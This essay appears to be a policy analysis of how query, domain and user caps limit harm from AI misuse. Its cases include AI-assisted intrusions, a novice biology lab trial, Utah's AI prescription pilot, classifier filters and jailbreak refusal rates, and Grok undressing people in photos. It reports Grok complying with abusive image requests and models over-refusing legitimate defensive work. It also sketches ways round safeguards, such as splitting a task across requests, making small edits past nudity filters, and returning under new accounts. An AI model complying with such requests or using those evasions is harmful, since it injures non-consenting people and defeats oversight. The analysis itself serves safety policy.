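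Spread over seven weeks, 1,088 prompts come to about 22 a day, no more than many programmers send. To halve the hacker's use, Anthropic would have had to limit every customer to 11 prompts a day. The hacker could have made up the difference by opening a second account or by doing more of the work with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which he or she was already using in the attack. Each company can cap only its own customers, so someone who uses two companies' models has two allowances.

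### Breaches that reached thousands of organisations

The activist in the fourth case attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. This one person used Claude to build a search engine that let anybody look up, by name, people connected with a particular political movement. Its tens of millions of entries combined newly stolen data with older leaks. The campaign ran entirely on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so every request counted against those customers' limits.

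Anthropic published that case in September 2026 with several others from the previous nine months. A Russian-linked espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African agency. Chinese-speaking hackers, at least two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into a company that supplies online software to businesses and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A similar breach reached thousands of organisations.

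Those organisations could have been harmed without using Claude or knowing that their supplier was under attack. The harm spread because one supplier held data for so many customers, and it depended little on how many requests the criminals sent.

According to CyberScoop, the report shows that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. The cases support that, but they don't show how much damage the same people would have done without AI. The attackers relied on familiar weaknesses, and in several of the most serious breaches a person directed every step. Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and novel, so they are poor evidence of how often a few people do great harm through commercial models, though they are good evidence that it can happen.

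On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) of a marked rise in attacks using AI since September. The attackers combine software originally meant for authorised security tests with what the agency called "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reported that some incidents took services offline and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network. One of the testing programs, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

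Query caps do little about open models or resold access. Still, the NCSC saw no new kinds of attack. The agency thinks ordinary good security would prevent nearly everything it has seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

### What novices managed in a laboratory

In biology, the worry is that a model might give an untrained person the knowledge to make a dangerous virus. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do. But a model that can answer experts' questions may not be able to help a beginner do the work.

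In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that difference in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. For eight weeks, participants worked individually on tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

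Only four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Chance alone could easily produce a difference this small.

The AI group did better on some parts of the work. Of that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

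The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but few people in either group did, so even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The usage figures are more relevant to query caps. People in the AI group averaged 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 each over the trial and about 65,000 for the whole group. Those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Only four people in the group finished despite all those prompts, which suggests that a single answer can't turn a beginner into a virologist.

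The hacker in Mexico used only slightly more prompts than the average novice in the laboratory. Claude could carry out much of the intrusion by running commands on government computers, whereas in the laboratory AI could only tell people what to do. The novices still had to measure tiny volumes accurately, keep their cells free of contamination, and recognise by eye when something had gone wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because watching someone do a procedure teaches more than reading about it. The AI group found the models less helpful as the weeks went by.

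Someone trying to make a weapon would also face obstacles that the trial removed. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the separate steps into a finished product. But unlike the participants, an attacker could continue past eight weeks and study outside working hours.

AI helped novices far more on computer-based tasks, which have none of these physical obstacles. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult written, multiple-choice and programming problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did even better without the novices.

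These results are weaker evidence about people with laboratory experience. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A single answer could be decisive for a trained person who is missing one piece of knowledge, but neither study tested that case.

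The biology cases that Anthropic described in September involved working scientists. One spent about an hour using Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. But the cases suggest that the most capable users may need only modest help, well within any normal usage limit.

The laboratory trial also used models that are now more than a year old, and the researchers warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. Newer evidence is still thin. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the AI company's new Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better than Moonshot's Kimi K3 did. The trial lasted five hours per person, involved no laboratory work, and produced no statistically significant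 result. Reflection has only begun laboratory trials.

Even a much larger effect might not increase the danger proportionally. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a future version of the trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. They presumably expected other obstacles to stop many of the novices AI had helped.

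The strong form of the claim therefore looks wrong for novices using 2025 models, but it remains possible for experts and for the models of late 2026.

### A one-in-a-billion chance

Even if a single answer very rarely leads to disaster, people send AI models an enormous number of queries. Suppose that each query independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of a severe outcome. Write p for that chance and n for the number of queries. Then:

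chance of at least one severe outcome = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a billion queries, the chance is about 63%. With a million, it is about 0.1%. A query cap that cuts use a thousandfold would therefore make the outcome very unlikely, but it would not reduce the harm if the outcome occurred.

This calculation suits accidents, such as a rare error in medical or engineering advice, where nobody intends the harm and all users are about equally likely to encounter it. It does not suit deliberate misuse, because the dangerous queries come from a few people who are trying to do harm and will keep asking until they get what they need.

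For deliberate misuse, the number to count is the number of determined users who get in. Suppose there are k of them, and each has a chance q of succeeding, independently of the others:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If twenty attackers each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, almost the same as for the billion random queries. If the provider cuts total use from a billion queries to a million by turning away honest customers, but all twenty attackers keep their access, the chance is still 64%, whereas the formula for accidents would predict a fall to 0.1%. If the provider instead keeps every honest customer and removes 18 of the attackers, the chance falls to about 10%, although total use has hardly changed.

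A limit on each account lowers q only if it leaves attackers with fewer queries than they need. For the Mexican hacker, the limit would have had to be a few prompts a day, and even that would have worked only if the hacker could not get another account.

### When one event outweighs all the others

In both formulas, a severe outcome has a fixed size. Real losses vary, and in some fields the largest event accounts for most of the total. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. Wealth is also heavy-tailed, since one billionaire in a crowd of a thousand people can own more than everyone else combined, whereas the tallest person adds hardly more to the crowd's total height than anyone else.

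Suppose, for illustration, that attacks costing 100 times as much are only ten times as rare:

| Number of attacks | Cost of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 million |
| 100 | $1 million | $100 million |
| 10 | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 1 | $10 billion | $10 billion |

The single largest attack accounts for 90% of the total. Preventing all 1,000 of the smallest would save less than 0.1%.

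A cap that randomly prevented nine attacks in ten would reduce the expected loss by 90%. Usually the $10 billion attack would be among those prevented, and the total loss would be fairly small. But one time in ten that attack would still happen, and the total loss would be at least $10 billion, nearly as much as with no cap.

The usual mathematical model for such losses is the Pareto distribution. If m is the smallest possible loss, then for any larger amount x:

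chance that a loss exceeds x = (m / x)^α

The exponent α describes how quickly large losses become rare. In the table it is about 0.5, because losses 100 times as large are a tenth as common. When α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite unless something limits the largest loss. However many attacks an insurer has seen, a bigger one can still raise the average, so a few quiet years are weak evidence that the danger is small.

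Australia's A$10,000 limit rules out extreme losses because no client can lose more than that. A query cap may reduce the number of attacks, but extremely harmful ones remain possible.

The documented intrusions look heavy-tailed, at least by the number of organisations affected. The extortion case affected at least 17 organisations, the Mexican case nine and the activist's campaign 14. The two breaches of software suppliers affected about 200 and "thousands". Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, that one breach accounts for nearly 90% of the organisations in all five cases. The comparison is rough because Anthropic selected most of the cases and a breach can be anything from trivial to ruinous for an organisation. The well-documented cases are too few to estimate α, but they give no reason to expect the harm an attacker causes to stay in proportion to how much the attacker uses the AI.

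### Catching long campaigns early

Defenders of query caps can reply that serious misuse rarely consists of one request. The Mexican hacker came back for 34 sessions, and each was another chance to notice the attack. On this view, a cap only has to slow an attack enough for somebody else to stop it.

How much a cap helps depends on what catches the attacker. Suppose an automatic filter checks every request, and each request has a 0.3% chance of raising an alarm that ends the campaign. An attacker who needs 1,088 requests then has about a 4% chance of finishing, whether they take a day or a year, so a cap that slows them down adds no protection.

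A cap helps when catching an attacker takes time, for example because investigators must piece together evidence or victims must notice a break-in. Suppose the chance of catching the attacker is 5% each day. At 200 requests a day, the attacker needs five or six days and has about a 76% chance of finishing. At 22 a day, the attack takes seven weeks, and the chance of finishing falls to about 8%. Opening ten accounts would restore the original speed but give investigators ten accounts to find and possibly a pattern that links them.

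Monitoring has a mixed record. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse that it found through automated checks and its own investigations. Monitoring therefore catches many people, but nobody knows how many it misses. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign itself, before the attackers had got into most of their targets. In Mexico, by contrast, the hacker worked for weeks, and according to published reports, Gambit exposed the operation.

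Both calculations also assume that an attack does no harm until its last request, but data thieves start taking data much earlier. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the criminals went from first access to stealing data in bulk within hours. In another, they used a single stolen credential to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If investigators have a 5% chance of catching an attacker each day, they have less than a 1% chance of catching one within three hours.

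The damage from an intrusion has no fixed relation to the number of requests, unlike the theft of a model's weights, which form a file of known size. The Mexican theft averaged about 180,000 taxpayer records per prompt, but a single prompt might expose all of the records or none, so stopping a campaign halfway doesn't necessarily prevent half the harm.

Victims can also do some of the monitoring themselves. According to Martin, the NCSC finds current attack software noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that future versions may be stealthier. An organisation that monitors its own network can catch an attacker who uses an open-weight model, which no AI company can do. It can also respond to the first signs of a break-in without knowing which model is involved.

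Banning an attacker may not keep them out for long. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a covert service for biology researchers in countries where it does not sell Claude, and worked with partners to take down the networks that had disguised their location. The operator returned within days and was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

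## Limits by subject: cyber, biology and a prescription pilot

A domain cap blocks a subject for everybody, so it still applies to a banned user who returns under another name. It works best on a product that can do only one job, such as an AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra can do far more than their developers want the public to use them for, so a cap on them has to separate permitted uses from forbidden ones.

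### Prescription renewals in Utah

In 2024 Utah created an AI office that can waive some state rules for companies testing AI under its supervision. In October 2025 the office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a health start-up, whose system began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) is the signed contract, despite its title.

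It lists 192 drugs. Most treat common conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, and the list also includes contraceptives and vitamins. A few, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, can do serious damage if a patient should no longer be taking them. The contract excludes controlled substances, and the company left out injectable drugs for safety. The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a new drug or change a treatment.

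A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. The system checks the prescription against a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor. The contract reduces the doctors' role in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
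|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic has described the first phase differently. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs*, reported that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, which would mean 2,250 renewals across the contract's nine categories. The difference matters most for riskier drugs, such as those that prevent blood clots. Only five of the 192 drugs are in that category, so doctors might see very few renewals of them among the first 250 patients.

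The pilot was still in its first phase in August, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the other 9%. A second doctor then reviewed that 9%, which brought the share of recommended renewals approved by at least one doctor to 97%. Doctors thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious.

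That leaves 3% of recommended renewals, or 300 in every 10,000, that neither doctor approved. Many of those might have done no harm. The State of Utah's own slides, *Healthcare AI*, report that doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other.

But the sample was small, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. They also judged each case from what the system had collected, so they could not notice a symptom it had failed to ask about. The American College of Physicians (ACP) was therefore right to argue in June that agreement rates alone don't show that the system is safe to use without a doctor. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

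About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found possible weaknesses to deliberate attempts to fool the system. A doctor had approved every renewal, so this record is mostly evidence about the system and the doctors together. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because doctors were still reviewing every renewal.

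### How much harm one renewal can do

One bad renewal gives one patient up to 90 days' supply of a drug that a clinician had already prescribed. The patient could die, but a single renewal cannot injure thousands of people as a computer intrusion can. Total harm therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of renewals.

On the first of the five conditions, the contract limits the harm per renewal but not the number of patients. The founders expected tens of thousands in the first year. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Nolan that even a small error rate can cause real harm at that scale, and a faulty software update could repeat one mistake for everyone taking the same drug. If Utah had closed the pilot after 1,250 patients, it would have known the maximum number the system could injure.

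The harm also falls mostly on the patient, although some of the listed drugs cause drowsiness and a drowsy patient may drive. The list contains no antibiotics, whose overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. Doctronic's founders hope to add new prescriptions for antibiotics, which would weaken this condition.

The other three conditions hold fairly well. The identity check is partly meant to stop one person from collecting extra refills through several accounts. A thief who copied the software would gain very little, because the copy would not come with the legal authority to renew prescriptions, which Doctronic cannot transfer without the state's consent. The company also cannot add a drug by itself, because the state controls the list and has already removed one drug from it.

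The state may still loosen the limits, as Canadian regulators did for cryptocurrency platforms. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted system without facing the original level of scrutiny. By October, Utah's experiment also covered pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and the state had asked its medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes these three pilots and the original one.

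An injured patient can trace the harm to a particular renewal, because the system must log every decision and tell the pharmacist that an AI made it. The contract preserves the patient's right to sue. It does not require insurance, but Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers the AI. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello said courts had not yet decided whether the company is responsible for mistakes as a prescribing doctor would be. The state later had the pilot's terms changed to clarify liability. Insurance does not limit the injury, but an insurer can at least investigate and price this kind of harm.

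### How filters block a subject

A general-purpose model is much harder to confine to permitted subjects. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public as the safer version of Mythos 5, but Fable 5 had the same hacking and biology skills, and separate programs had to block users from using them.

These programs are classifiers, which read a request, or the answer as the model writes it, and estimate how likely it is to involve a forbidden subject. If the estimate passes a threshold, the provider blocks the exchange. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work.

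If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones, it blocks 990 harmful requests and misses ten. It also blocks 9,990 harmless requests, so about 91% of the requests it blocks are harmless. This happens even with an accurate classifier because misuse is rare.

Anthropic reduced that drawback by sending flagged requests to another model instead of refusing them. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered, and the user was told. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions never triggered the switch.

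OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with several layers of safeguards. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added classifiers, some of which read the model's internal calculations as well as the text. It also investigates suspicious use afterwards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, Astra found two new flaws and used them in an attack on browser software.

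The standard version refuses advanced security tasks such as writing a demonstration exploit, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. At first only a small group of testers could use those functions, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

### How much the filters stop

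When nobody tried to get around Fable 5's classifiers, they prevented it from making any progress on Anthropic's hacking tests. An outside partner then sent harmful requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. These were single requests, though, and a real attacker can keep adjusting their approach.

Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic concedes that preventing all such jailbreaks is probably impossible and aims to make them so slow and costly that they can be detected before anyone uses them widely. Narrower jailbreaks are easier to find, and one of them led to the government's restrictions three days after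 the launch.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card explains that OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so the comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage. It also says that the tests leave out the classifiers that protect the public version, so attackers should succeed less often in practice.

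A filter that refuses 91.5% of harmful requests may still stop few people who keep trying. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would get through at least once in ten attempts about 59% of the time, and in 30 attempts about 93% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and repeated failures give the provider a reason to look at the account.

The companies publish less about how often they block honest users. Anthropic's figure implies that up to one session in 20 involved a switch to Opus 4.8, but it doesn't show how many of those sessions were harmless. OpenAI says Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessor, but that its safeguards may wrongly stop work, including work unrelated to security. When the monitoring flags an API customer's task, the task simply ends. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*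 (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges the limits will also prevent some legitimate defensive work.

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, writes that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model. The safeguards stopped a victim from using Anthropic's models to defend itself, and they would not have stopped an attacker using the same Chinese model.

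Biologists could use less of Fable 5 than most users could. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer certain this was enough. It therefore redirected most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and admitted that the safeguards were too broad. In the same announcement, it reported that Mythos 5 had made parts of Anthropic's own drug design work about ten times faster. A university laboratory without special access could not get some of that benefit.

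According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic adjusted its safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners.

### The same question from a defender and an attacker

The main objection to domain caps is that even a better classifier could not always separate harmful requests from legitimate ones. Security teams and thieves often ask for the same things, and a vaccine researcher may need the same facts about a virus as someone planning an attack. If the two requests are worded identically, no classifier can tell them apart from the text alone, so the provider has to answer both or block both.

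Blocking both attackers and legitimate users makes sense for a few subjects with hardly any legitimate use. For most of security and biology, it would deny the model to the people who repair software and develop treatments, who greatly outnumber the attackers.

A user can also divide a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. The classifier from the earlier example would catch an open request for the whole task 99% of the time, but it flags only 1% of innocent questions. If the task needs 20 answers and the classifier flags each request at that 1% rate, the chance that all 20 get through is 0.99^20, or about 82%.

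To divide a task, an attacker must know its parts and how to combine the answers. Beginners usually need help with this, so the objection is weaker for them and stronger for experts.

### Judging the account instead of the request

Developers reply that they can judge requests together. Twenty questions that each look harmless may form an obvious pattern. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. When an account seems risky, OpenAI gives its monitoring more context from other conversations and makes Astra refuse a wider range of security questions from that account.

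There is some evidence that context helps. In OpenAI's tests, Astra did better than earlier models on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message revealed the user's intent. But these were conversations with one user, and they provide little evidence about a skilled attacker who is hiding a technical project or dividing it among several accounts.

Reviewing an account also takes time, and a suspicious pattern may appear only after the user has most of the answers. Anthropic deletes nearly all the stored traffic after 30 days, while the hacker who attacked the Mexican government worked for about seven weeks. A month of traffic would probably have been enough to recognise that attack, but might not be enough for a slower one. Storing traffic for longer would help investigators, but it would also mean keeping more of every honest customer's confidential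 work.

Identity checks deal more directly with identical requests from different people. Under trusted access, Anthropic can remove the cyber filters for a vetted security team while keeping the biology filters, and do the reverse for a vetted laboratory. Each group gets the skills it needs, and a stolen login exposes only part of what the model can do. This is better than a single rule for everybody, but for the most valuable subjects it turns the domain cap into a user cap, which brings all the difficulties of vetting.

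A domain cap on a general model therefore lowers the probability of harm but does not bound it. The reduction may be large, particularly for unskilled users and people who ask openly. When the filter works, Fable 5's user gets only what Opus 4.8 can offer, but when it fails, the user gets help from a model with all of Mythos 5's abilities and can use that help against any number of people. By contrast, someone who deceived Utah's prescription system would still have to collect the medicine from a pharmacist, who would know that an AI had approved it.

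## Grok's image editing and harm to people who are not users

A mistake by Utah's prescription system is most likely to harm the patient who requested the renewal. By contrast, when users of the social network X began telling Grok to undress people in photographs in late December 2025, they harmed people who usually had not asked the model for anything.

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owned X. It has a public account on X and replies to people who mention it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how this made abuse simpler. Previously, someone who wanted a sexual fake had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere. On X, a user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result in the same conversation.

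### How many images

Use of Grok's image editing rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate, gives the best-known estimate of how many of Grok's images were sexualised. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. An AI tool classed 12,995 of them (65%) as photorealistic images of people in sexual positions, underwear, swimwear or similar. That implies about three million such images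 across all 4.6 million, or 190 a minute. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of apparent children, which implies about 23,000 in total.

Because the sample is so large, the estimate of three million has a margin of sampling error of only about 30,000 either way, at 95% confidence. The figure for children is less precise because it is based on 101 images, and the true total could plausibly be from 19,000 to 28,000. The AI tool's mistakes and the broad definition matter more to the main estimate than sampling error does. The Center did not examine the requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many people had consented or were already wearing swimwear.

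The New York Times reached a lower figure by counting only women. It ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, found people in minimal clothing in 53% of 20,000 images from the last week of December. The detection company Copyleaks gave a much lower estimate of about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, according to Indicator, but it counted only the images in the stream it observed. The total number of sexualised images was very probably above a million, though nobody knows how many were made without the consent of the people shown.

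### The paywall

X first responded with a user cap. On 8 January (9 January in the Center's account), it restricted Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues report that this significantly reduced the number of images.

Subscribers could still use Grok to undress strangers in images, and Futurism noted that Grok's website still produced graphic images for free. The paywall did not satisfy regulators, and within days Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 10% of X's worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

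### The block on editing real people

On 14 January X added a domain cap that applied to all users, including subscribers. X said they could no longer ask Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The cap did not cover Grok's separate app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

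The best measurement of what remained on X comes from Fontana and colleagues, who collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. Grok produced an image in about 51,000 of them. An AI model screened the 50,041 whose images were still available, and a researcher reviewed everything it flagged. In 1,526 conversations, or about 3%, a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture.

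Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the limits, so they do not say whether abuse had fallen. The other counts suggest it fell a lot. In late December, at least a quarter of the messages mentioning Grok in Bouchaud's sample asked for an image. By February and March, only 2.5% of conversations with Grok contained an image. The share of images that were abusive also looks far lower than in January, although a count of explicit requests is much stricter than a count of swimwear. Some of the fall might have happened without the limits, because a craze Musk helped start may have faded.

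Abuse continued throughout the five weeks of the study. Users bypassed the block by asking for small changes, such as an open button, sheer fabric or a different pose, which a nudity filter would easily miss. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that sexualised images of celebrities were still on xAI's platform.

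### Blocks by country

X also stopped Grok from generating images of real people in revealing clothing in places where such images are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. X introduced this limit at about the same time as the editing block, so their effects are hard to separate. The limit also has a gap, since blocking users in Britain does not stop a user elsewhere from making such an image of a British woman.

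SpaceDaily reported that several countries went further and banned Grok. But a country-level block lasts only while someone maintains it. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) explained that a service that has blocked British users can easily become available to them again. Ofcom cannot ask a court to disrupt such a service while it is complying, and it wants the power to do so in advance.

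### The investigations by late 2026

On 14 October Ofcom moved on to deciding whether X had broken its duty to protect people in Britain from illegal content. It narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints because X had fixed its age checks for pornography, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The article also cites a Reuters finding that Grok kept making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

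Six days later, Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that X "has changed" and admitted that Ofcom had not known what Grok was doing until it investigated (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *The work of Ofcom*, transcript, 2026). A regulator that learns this late what a product does could hardly have set a suitable cap on it beforehand.

The European Commission opened its own investigation in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. It had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, criticised X for never assessing Grok in its three annual risk reports. One of those reports had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect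 that week, but Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help if the Commission does not enforce existing ones.

TechSpot reported that France, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil also opened investigations. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The states allege that the company deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. In *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports X's reply that the people responsible had broken its terms and worked hard to get around its protections.

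### Why limiting users did not contain the harm

Australia's fintech sandbox caps the number of clients, and those clients are the people who can lose money, so the cap limits losses. Grok's paywall limited who could make requests, but the person harmed could be someone else. In Bouchaud's sample, 97.5% of those who mentioned Grok in a reply were replying to somebody else's post. Many victims had X accounts, and some were teenagers who had asked Grok for a harmless picture of themselves before strangers asked for a sexual one. Victims who had never used Grok were no safer. In a Tennessee lawsuit, one plaintiff says abusers used her school yearbook and homecoming photographs.

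A simple measure of the spread of such images is the number of times someone views one:

total views = users × images per user × viewers per image

A user cap fixes only the first of these. Some invented figures show how little that can settle:

| Abusive users | Images each | Viewers per image | Total views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 100 | 200,000 |
| 100 | 2 | 100 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 20 | 100 | 200,000 |
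| 100 | 2 | 10,000 | 2,000,000 |

If a cap removes 90% of users but those who remain are ten times as active as the average user was before the cap, it does not reduce total harm. If their images also spread further, total harm can rise.

Activity varied widely among the 839 users behind the 1,526 cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed. Nine of those users made 309 of the cases. A cap that shut out the other 830, 99% of the abusers, would have left a fifth of the abuse. The researchers conclude that restricting repeat offenders could "mitigate (but not eliminate)" the problem. A query cap would not have eliminated it either, since 839 of the 1,526 cases would have remained even if X had somehow limited each user to one abusive image in five weeks.

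The number of viewers is even harder to control, because anyone who sees an image can save it and post it again. Suppose each copy leads, on average, to *r* further copies. If *r* is below 1, then:

total copies = 1 / (1 − r)

With *r* at 0.5, one image becomes two copies, and with *r* at 0.9 it becomes ten. At 1 or above, the copying continues until no one is left who wants to share the image. Removing an image quickly lowers *r*, but suspending the user who requested it does not, especially since the original post belongs to Grok's account.

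X says it removes illegal content and suspends accounts. But in early January, Bouchaud found most of the images still online. Fontana and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers reported sexual fakes to X. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images they reported as non-consensual nudity, but it promptly removed those they reported for breach of copyright.

Search engines can keep linking a person's name to a sexual deepfake after the image is gone. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, including about one in six of the women, to sexual deepfakes made with various tools. For 37 members, search engines still listed a page under their name, though the content may have been removed or never existed.

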